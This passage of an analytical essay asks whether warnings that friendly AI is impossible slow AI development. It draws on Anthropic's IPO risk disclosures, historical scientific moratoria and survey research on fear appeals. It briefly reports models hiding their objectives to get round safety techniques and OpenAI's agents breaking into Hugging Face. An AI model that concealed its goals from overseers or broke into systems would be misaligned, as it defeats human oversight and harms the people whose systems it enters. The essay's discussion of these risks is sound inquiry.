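The letter clearly failed to produce a pause. It's much harder to argue that it made anyone go faster, since ChatGPT had already shown investors how popular the technology could be. The letter also didn't claim that safe AI was impossible. Its writers asked for time to develop shared safety rules, which suggests they thought such rules could help. Yudkowsky thought they asked for too little. In an essay for TIME that month, he called for a total halt, with international agreements that would allow governments to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A reporter brought up the essay at a White House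 briefing, so the stronger message did reach people with power.

### What did Anthropic tell its investors?

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. In it, the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are might decline. It also warned that the harm from a disaster might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company admitted its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

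Investors bought the shares anyway. The offering was the largest ever, and Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November.

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, suggests that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The risk section took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. But companies must disclose risks to investors, and many of the 93 pages concern ordinary problems such as keeping staff and securing enough computing power.

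Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same document and got nearly the opposite impression. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. This counts against the idea that warnings of doom help sell shares. Investors also had ample reason to be interested without such warnings. On the web page for its offering, Anthropic led with faster science and cures for major diseases, and reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier.

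They also had little financial reason to be put off by it. If AI kills everyone, people who bought the shares will be no worse off than people who didn't, so an investor who cares only about money can ignore that outcome and consider only what the shares will be worth if humanity survives. The warning about insurance is different, because a disaster that bankrupts Anthropic but leaves its shareholders alive would cost them money. A warning about extinction may therefore affect share prices less than a warning about a much smaller disaster.

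The attention hazard does appear in one part of the prospectus. Mowshowitz identifies self-improving AI as the core of the business plan and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The Center for AI Safety complains that the company warns the public about this ability while presenting it to investors as an advantage. Both descriptions could be accurate accounts of the same system.

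### Would it have happened anyway?

Most of the technology behind today's AI did not depend on anyone's fear of superintelligence. Hinton kept working on neural networks out of curiosity. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, in 2017, and chip companies had been making faster processors for video games for years. Given Google's money and staff, somebody would very probably have built large language models without Yudkowsky.

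Without OpenAI, the race to sell chatbots might have started later. Google had a capable conversational model, LaMDA, by 2021, but did not offer the public a chatbot until after ChatGPT became popular. Anthropic also had such a model, but people from OpenAI founded the company, so its example isn't evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI. Nobody has measured how much the warnings sped AI up. A reasonable guess is a few years at most, mainly by giving Google more rivals.

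The number of competitors may matter more than the dates, since extra hostile teams make disaster more likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But Yudkowsky also helped to found the field of AI alignment, and Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Without the warnings, the race might have been slower, with almost nobody working on safety. Page might also have been left in charge of the most advanced AI, which by Musk's account would have been much worse.

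### The message the founders heard

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic acted on the message that superintelligence is dangerous but people can make it safe, so careful people should build it first. Altman's 2015 email to Musk followed the same logic. The impossibility claim contradicts the idea that people can make superintelligence safe, and without that idea there is no point in Dr. Good winning, however large the prize.

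DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all existed before Yudkowsky announced in April 2022 that he saw essentially no chance of survival, and before he began campaigning in February 2023 to persuade the public that nobody should build superintelligence. Their history is a good reason to worry about telling ambitious people that AI is dangerous and that someone responsible should be in charge of it, but it is very little evidence of what would happen if they believed that nobody could make it safe.

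People find it hard to believe that friendly AI is impossible. Musk launched xAI after Yudkowsky's change of message had become famous, and in 2024 Sutskever co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, whose name contradicts the impossibility claim. A listener can easily accept that AI will be powerful but reject the claim that it can't be controlled, in which case the warning draws their attention to AI without deterring them from building it.

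The weaker claim, that friendly AI is impossible to build in time, makes this easier, because an ambitious founder can fully accept Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about current techniques and still start a company that promises new ones.

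## Have scientists in other fields stopped when told their work was too dangerous?

Biologists have twice held back from exciting work because it might be dangerous. In 1974 geneticists put off some experiments with spliced DNA for about seven months while they worked out safety rules. Since 2024, researchers who had been working towards mirror-image bacteria have given up that goal. The physicists who built nuclear weapons mostly kept going. AI research has shrunk before, after prominent scientists argued that parts of it would not succeed.

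Scientists who believe their work will fail lose the reward for continuing, while those who believe it will succeed and harm everyone can still see the reward and have to decide to give it up. The claim that friendly AI is impossible is mainly a warning of harm, because an unfriendly superintelligence would work well enough to be dangerous.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have everything the other way round. Nobody has made one yet. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

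In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, who attended, told Ornes (2026) in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The bacteria might make long-lasting drugs, because the body breaks down mirror molecules slowly. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the foundation awarded $4 million that year to researchers who wanted to build mirror cells, and that funders in China and Europe supported related work.

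Chemists pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, but for decades hardly anyone pursued the point. Glass recalls that the 2019 meeting included no immunologists or specialists in infectious disease.

The change began with Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT whose biosecurity work had funding from the charity Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman then asked ecologists and immunologists, but none of them could reassure him. From late 2023 a larger group, including Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, set out to refute the idea that mirror cells would threaten humanity. The biologist Vaughn Cooper told The New York Times (2024) that they had all done their best to "shoot it down" and had failed.

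Thirty-eight scientists published the warning in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it either. It might therefore spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The group, most of whom had started out sceptical, said they could not rule this out, but did not claim it was certain.

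They also considered whether anyone could make mirror bacteria safely. Engineers could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but the bacteria might evolve to do without it, and somebody else could fairly easily remove the safeguard deliberately. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients but could not protect whole ecosystems. The group concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be so dangerous. This is relinquishment, and the argument for it is close to an impossibility claim, because it holds that scientists could build the organism but not control it.

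Adamala and her colleagues gave up their own work on mirror cells. "We're not going to do it," she told The New York Times. In the first half of 2025, people who had written the warning said in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. More than a year later, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) also found no group known to be working on it. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, though this may refer to projects from before the warning.

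Funders and institutions responded quickly but not uniformly:

- In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks.
- In November 2025 the funder Renaissance Philanthropy announced that it would not pay for research towards mirror organisms. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has made a similar commitment.
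- UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
- The British research funder UKRI only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.
- In July 2026 the White House barred federal funding for mirror-life research. Anyone who breaks the new policy could lose their federal money and be ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Restricting privately funded work would need Congress, and no government has yet banned the research by law.

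Some scientists think the alarm is premature. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist in Texas, told Ornes that this is "about position 382 on my list" of possible harms to the human race. Others point out that certain sugars already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and the immune system recognises both.

The sharpest disagreement is over mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that build proteins, and a mirror version could produce mirror drugs cheaply without any living organism. It would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Adamala would stop before making one, but Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, thinks mirror ribosomes are worth developing. Scientists easily agreed not to make mirror cells, which nobody needs, but they disagree about this useful step towards them. The leading AI companies are in much the same position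 with automated AI research.

Mirror life is the most encouraging precedent for Christiano's hope, because people who wanted to create it stopped after hearing a detailed argument that it would be disastrous. But mirror life was still a distant goal, and they haven't yet had to give up a working technology that would make them rich.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. Three years later, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA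 that could copy itself inside bacteria. Nobody had been hurt, and they acknowledged that the danger was only potential.

Researchers generally complied, even though the technique was new and very promising. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent it, so rivals had little reason to suspect that outsiders were trying to shut the field down.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. Some experiments would need sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and a few of the most dangerous had to wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal rules in June 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as experience showed that most of the work was safe. NIH's *Request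 for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the rules with a policy that covers all biological hazards.

The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that Asilomar, which scientists often remember as a triumph of conscience, was "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and work on guidelines didn't start until lawyers mentioned liability. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to clone the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team then destroyed the material and started again. By then Boyer had co-founded Genentech to sell what the technique could make.

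The geneticists also stopped expecting to start again. They had a list of worrying experiments, a date for a meeting and good reason to think that precautions would work. Asilomar is therefore a useful precedent for saying that friendly AI is impossible with present techniques, but a much weaker one for telling researchers that no precaution will ever be good enough, since nobody asked Berg's colleagues to give up their field. Similarly, in the AI pauses of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training, improved the barriers and resumed.

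### The atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in 1944 because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Late that year he heard that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he left around Christmas. He is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience. The others kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested their bomb in July.

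Rotblat described his colleagues' reasons for staying on the project in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985). Most often, they told him that they were curious whether their calculations were right and would debate the use of the bomb after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He believed that most had no moral qualms and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

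Almost nobody knew why Rotblat left, so a physicist with the same doubts would have had no way of knowing that anyone shared them, and his departure could not have started a wider exodus. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists at Los Alamos, asked him not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues, and the two men agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland.

The physicists were building a weapon to use on an enemy, and they only once faced the possibility that it would kill everyone. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, calculated that it almost certainly couldn't, and the project continued. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, recalled in his 1956 memoir that he would rather have accepted slavery under the Nazis than take a chance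 of ending humanity. That was easier to say once the war was won, but it suggests that the project might have stopped, despite the race with Germany, if Bethe had found a real danger. The physicists could settle the question with equations before they built anything, but nobody can yet do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

### The hydrogen bomb

Bethe later hoped that the hydrogen bomb would be proved impossible. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Teller tried to recruit him to build this far more powerful weapon. Bethe refused after talking it over with friends. President Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950, and that April Bethe argued against the weapon in *Scientific American*. The government objected to some of the technical details and made the magazine burn 3,000 copies.

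When the Korean War began that summer, Bethe agreed to help at Los Alamos after all. He later said he had hoped to find that nobody could make the bomb, which would have spared both superpowers a race to build it. For a while, calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others supported that hope, showing that Teller's original design would fizzle out. Then, in early 1951, Ulam and Teller worked out how to use an ordinary atomic bomb to compress the hydrogen fuel before igniting it. Bethe concluded that if Americans could do this, so could the Soviets, and he worked on the bomb. The same design changed the mood among Oppenheimer's advisers because it was "technically sweet".

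The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, with an explosion about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a similar design three years later.

Bethe's hope depended on the failure of one design, and one new idea was enough to end it. Yudkowsky raised much the same objection to impossibility claims in 2008, arguing that a single counterexample refutes a claim about every possible design. Claims that friendly AI is impossible with current techniques are just as vulnerable to a new idea, though in this case a breakthrough would be good news. The danger is a breakthrough that only seems to work. Los Alamos could test its new design by exploding it on a remote island, but a laboratory that believed it had solved friendliness would have to switch on a superintelligence to be sure.

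### *Perceptrons*

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify patterns. A simple version multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* examined what such machines can and can't do.

A small example shows the kind of limit they found. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. It then needs weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ such that

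$$0 \leq \theta, \qquad w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1+w_2 \leq \theta$$

The two middle conditions give $w_1+w_2 > 2\theta$, and $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$ because $\theta$ isn't negative. That contradicts the last condition, so no such weights exist for training to find.

A network with an extra layer between input and output can solve this problem easily. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could solve more problems, but nobody had a good way to train them. They offered only an "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to several layers would be "sterile". Researchers popularised an effective training method in 1986, and today's AI systems have many layers.

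In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist who interviewed many of the people involved, disputes the common account that the book killed neural network research for more than a decade. He found that the field was already in trouble in the mid-1960s. Several groups had failed to train networks with more than one layer and had moved to other work, such as signal processing or symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules. Minsky and Papert's arguments had also circulated for years before publication. In the United States, the main military funder of AI favoured symbolic methods. Olazaran argues that people came to treat the book as a proof against neural networks in general only as symbolic AI became established, and that this view of the book helped to justify symbolic AI's dominance.

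The book probably deepened the decline and gave funders a respectable reason not to reverse it, though a few researchers in America, Europe and Japan carried on. The mathematical result mattered less than what people thought it meant. They treated a theorem about single-layer networks and a hunch about multilayer ones as a single conclusion. Funders could similarly misread a theorem about friendly AI, taking a proof that no universal safety test exists as proof that safety research is pointless.

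### The Lighthill report

Four years later, pessimism had a more direct effect in Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic research, asked James Lighthill, a distinguished applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI. In his 1973 report, he saw value in industrial automation and in using computers to study the brain, but he was scathing about work meant to connect the two, especially general-purpose robots. He argued that programs that coped with toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively.

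Leading AI researchers argued with Lighthill on television, but he had already persuaded the people who controlled funding, and it dried up at all but a handful of British universities. Funding recovered in 1983, when the government launched a large computing programme because it feared competition from Japan, which had announced an ambitious plan to build "fifth generation" computers. Some of Lighthill's technical criticisms were still unanswered at the time.

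Readers of Lighthill or of Minsky and Papert only had to conclude that the money would do more good elsewhere, and weren't asked to sacrifice anything for the good of humanity. Saying that superintelligence is uncontrollable can't have the same effect, because superintelligence might still sound enormously powerful. The claim does remove one reason to build it, since nobody can get rich or win a war with a superintelligence that won't do what they want. But an AI company can make a great deal of money from weaker systems first, whereas Lighthill told his readers that even those would disappoint.

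### Why some stopped and others didn't

The cases differ in who would have had to stop, what they would have lost and how well they could check the warning.

| Case | Who could stop it | Money at stake | Rival to fear | Harmless substitute | How checkable the warning was | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria | A few groups and their funders | Small research grants | None yet | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Partly, without building the organism | Known projects stopped |
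| Recombinant DNA | Laboratories in a small new field | Little until 1976 | Other scientists | Less risky experiments | Gradually, under containment | Seven-month pause, then rules |
| Atomic bomb | The US government, with British help | About $2 billion | Germany, then Japan | None | Fire in the atmosphere: by calculation | Work continued |
| Hydrogen bomb | Two governments | Large military budgets | The other superpower | Ordinary atomic bombs | Feasibility: by calculation and testing | Both built it |
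| *Perceptrons* | A few funders and groups | Research grants | Symbolic AI, for funding | Symbolic AI | One layer: by proof; more layers: not then | Long decline, then revival |
| Lighthill report | Mainly one British funder | Research grants | None until Japan's plan | Other computing research | By looking at results | About ten years of cuts |
| Superintelligence | Several companies and governments | Trillions of dollars | Other companies and countries | Weaker or narrower AI, for many uses | Only partly before someone builds it | Partial, temporary pauses |

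Superintelligence most closely resembles the hydrogen bomb in how few groups are building it and in their fear of a rival. As with mirror life, a few organisations could stop most of the work at the frontier, but each AI organisation expects the others to continue. No single funder could now curtail AI research as the Science Research Council did in Britain in 1973.

In this small sample, work tended to continue when there was a rival. Both bomb projects had an enemy to beat, and British AI regained its funding when Japan looked threatening. Kalra and colleagues worry that mirror life could become a race too. They want the United States to commit to not building it, even if it suspects another country of trying, and to avoid secrecy and hostile statements that might provoke a race. That makes sense if a mirror organism would harm whoever made it, since matching a rival would only add a second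 source of catastrophe. The same advice would apply to an uncontrollable superintelligence, but governments would first have to believe that nobody could control it.

People also need less proof of danger before they stop if they have a good substitute. In the two-laboratory game, even a small risk could make restraint stable when winning was only slightly better than nobody building. If chemists can make mirror molecules anyway, a mirror bacterium adds little, which would help to explain why biologists stopped without being sure of disaster. Existing AI provides some of what people want from superintelligence, but developers promise that superintelligence will do far more, such as cure most diseases. For someone who believes them, winning is worth much more, and a moderate risk won't be enough to make them stop.

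Checking the danger is difficult in both fields, because the first real test could be the disaster. Kalra and colleagues warn that containment might become impossible as soon as the first mirror organism is created, just as Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second chance with superintelligence. But biologists can test important parts of the argument safely, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that researchers at two British universities have proposed a way to detect mirror life that others could first try on ordinary cells.

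AI researchers can test today's models for deception, but nobody knows how well the results carry over to something much smarter, which leaves more room for honest disagreement. Adamala's group could ask immunologists, who had a mature science to draw on, what would go wrong. There is no equivalent science of superintelligence, and the typical AI researcher still thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

It's impossible to tell from so few cases which difference matters most. Research on mirror life had little money behind it, no rival racing to get there first, good substitutes, and a danger that experts could partly check, while the hydrogen bomb was pursued by a government that was determined to build it and faced a powerful rival. Timing may matter as much as any of these. Biologists raised the alarm at least ten years before anyone could build a mirror bacterium and before any company depended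 on one. Yudkowsky also began warning about superintelligence early, but much of the research that led towards it was useful and profitable at every stage.

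## Does a hopeless message move people to act or to give up?

Warnings about AI usually make people somewhat more worried, but few of them then treat it as an urgent problem. The likely explanation, from psychologists who study frightening messages, is that people act on a fear when they can see something useful to do and otherwise tend to push it out of their minds. The claim that friendly AI is impossible gives people a strong reason to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, but those who think nobody can stop it may conclude that everyone is going to die, and give up.

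### Can a warning change people's minds?

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing will understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. They surveyed the audience before and after. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate among the 89 people who answered both times of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50% to 70%.

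That makes the change look bigger than it was. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer at all. Newcomers moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
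| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

People who already know an argument have probably adjusted to it, so hearing it again should move them less. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have been better able to follow the counterarguments, though only two experts changed their answers. If the pattern is real, it's discouraging for anyone hoping to persuade AI researchers, who have heard the warning many times.

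The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and there was no control group. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares, who also co-wrote the study. The survey had no questions about whether people planned to do anything about AI, and no follow-up to check whether they still felt the same a month later.

Randomised experiments give better evidence that warnings affect beliefs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI catastrophes, while others read about present harms or benefits, or saw no headlines. In the two experiments that used a five-point scale for AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings by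 about a quarter of a point. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, as critics of such warnings had feared they would, and participants still worried more about those harms than about catastrophes.

Whether something has already gone wrong may matter more than who gives the warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which the research firm tested two scripts. The first cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second replaced them with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, many were horrified, and the idea of a catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering. The firm had also changed other parts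 of the script and did not assign people to the two versions at random, so the break-in may not explain all of the difference.

An incident like this is less helpful to someone arguing that friendly AI is impossible. It makes the danger more believable, but OpenAI then tightened its security and resumed training, and many people will conclude from this that engineers can fix such problems.

### Why do worried people do so little?

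In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

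"Don't care" is probably too harsh, since some of these voters may think that extinction is a long way off or that politicians can't prevent it. People can also support a policy without making it their top priority. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 national survey that Americans who saw more risk in AI were more likely to favour slowing it down or banning advanced systems. The people in Engagious's groups supported policies such as government testing and an emergency off switch whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Campaigners therefore seem to find it easier to win support than to turn it into pressure on politicians.

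The extended parallel process model, a theory of how people respond to frightening messages, offers one reason. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* (2019) describes two steps. People first judge how severe the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious enough, they consider whether they can do anything that would work. If they think they can, they deal with the danger, for example by putting the phone away. Otherwise they deal with the fear, perhaps by telling themselves that they are good at texting while driving.

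Researchers still disagree about how well this works in practice. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021) describes a long dispute over whether frightening people improves their behaviour or mostly makes them defensive. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages often improved people's attitudes to vaccines and their intentions to get them, with stronger effects on attitudes. The only study that measured what people did found that adding a frightening message made no difference to how many got a tetanus vaccination.

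If the model is right, the same warning could affect different listeners in opposite ways. "Nobody can make superintelligence safe, so nobody should build it" includes a remedy. A researcher who trains models can act on it by changing jobs, and the head of a laboratory can do much more. A voter can only sign a petition or write to a politician, and may reasonably doubt that either will help. Anyone who believes that somebody will build superintelligence regardless is also left without a remedy. People who publicise the impossibility claim therefore need to persuade the public that stopping is possible, which is a separate and arguably harder argument.

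Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think campaigners should talk to the public about something other than extinction. They asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI, four at a time, and choose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages did badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover.

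The survey ranked the messages against each other, so it can't show that the extinction messages were worse than saying nothing. It also didn't measure whether people acted on the messages they found compelling. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of political action as the answer, and often felt it was up to them to retrain. Talking about other issues instead of extinction has another drawback, because parents worried about chatbots may be satisfied by a law that protects children but doesn't restrict superintelligence research.

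### Does gloom make people work harder?

Researchers have tested gloomy messages about climate change on a much larger scale. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tried 11 kinds of message or exercise on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one designed to arouse negative emotions raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, the largest increase of the 11.

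Participants could then plant real trees by doing a tedious task. They searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and a charity planted one tree for every page they finished, up to eight. None of the 11 approaches got people to finish more pages than a control group that had read a literary passage, and the gloomy one seems to have made them finish fewer. The gloomy approach also reduced support for climate policies among people who began with low or moderate belief in climate change.

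The gloomy message may have reduced tree planting because it took time to read, not because it made people lose hope. The approaches that seemed to reduce tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so participants may have just wanted to finish the survey. Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* by using a task in which both options took the same time. After one of the same 11 approaches or a control text, 3,055 people from six countries chose between resting for ten seconds and spending ten seconds clicking boxes to earn money for a charity. Making climate change feel closer to home consistently increased the effort people made for the climate, although it had seemed to reduce tree planting. The gloomy message was not one of the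 two approaches with consistent benefits.

A smaller piece of evidence points the same way as the tree-planting result. *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity* (2024) reports that "doom-and-gloom" arguments made people slightly less willing to do a real task for the environment, though the effect appeared only when the researchers combined all their studies. Overall, there is good evidence that gloom encourages people to pass on a message, little evidence that it makes them work harder, and suggestive but weak evidence that it makes them give up.

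Exaggerated warnings can also look dishonest. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, showed British adults ordinary climate headlines and more extreme ones with phrases like "climate apocalypse". The control group rated the extreme headlines as more manipulative, with a score of 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.3 for the ordinary ones. Those who found the extreme headlines more manipulative also had weaker intentions to help the environment, and O'Boyle and colleagues concluded that campaigners should reconsider messages of doom.

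Their own experiment gives a reason to doubt that suspicion weakened people's intentions to act. Half of the 521 participants watched a video about emotional manipulation in headlines, which raised the rating of the extreme headlines to 5.3. If suspicion discouraged people, that group should have been less willing to act, but its intentions were almost identical to the control group's. People who already cared less about the climate may just have been quicker to call the headlines manipulative.

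None of this applies directly to AI, because reducing emissions requires millions of people to change their habits, whereas a few hundred people might be able to stop the most advanced AI research. A message that is widely shared but changes few people's behaviour could still work if one of the people it reaches runs a laboratory or a government.

### Did the warnings move governments?

Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 received more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had been saying similar things for years. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and accused it of neglecting safety, his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million.

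Politicians from different parties responded within about 48 hours. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

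In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law.

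The companies accepted something much milder. On 29 September they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, but its commitments are voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those measures are a sensible response to the news that AI companies have been careless, but they would be a strange response to the news that nobody can make superintelligence safe, because an auditor could only confirm that the company had failed.

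It's also unclear how much the warnings contributed to this. Between Sharma's post and Coxon's, Americans turned against the data centres that AI companies depend on. Lichtenberg reports that until February or March 2026, the public was evenly split between support, opposition and indecision. By September, at least 71% opposed having a data centre in their area, which made data centres less popular than nuclear plants, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Politicians who criticised AI companies could therefore expect support from people who had never thought about extinction.

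This anger has also had more concrete results than the fear of superintelligence. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. Companies can build elsewhere, so this may not slow AI much. But people who object to the noise and the electricity bills may be the most effective allies of campaigners who want to stop superintelligence.

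Coxon's post may also have spread partly because it was already spreading. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible when they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. Lichtenberg says a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon was more credible than Leike or Sharma.

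A related idea, the information cascade, shows how a popular view can rest on very little evidence. Suppose people start with no opinion about a warning, and each studies it privately and reaches the right verdict two times out of three. The first two both conclude that it is true and say so. A third person, whose own study suggests that it is false, now has two verdicts against one and would be sensible to go along with the others, as would everyone after that. A thousand people could endorse the warning on the basis of two people's research, and if the warning is false, there is a one in nine chance that the first two will both get it wrong.

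A cascade might still help developers to stop, because a post that everyone has seen can make developers' worries common knowledge. But if many people were only copying one another, they could lose interest as quickly as they gained it, and an international agreement would have to last for decades.

### Does the message discourage safety researchers?

Safety researchers have the most obvious reason to give up if friendly AI is impossible. In 2016 the blog Nintil argued that their work might be futile:

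1. Nobody can design an AI that is provably friendly.
2. Even if somebody could, another developer might not use the design.
3. AI researchers share their work, so other superintelligences would soon follow the first.
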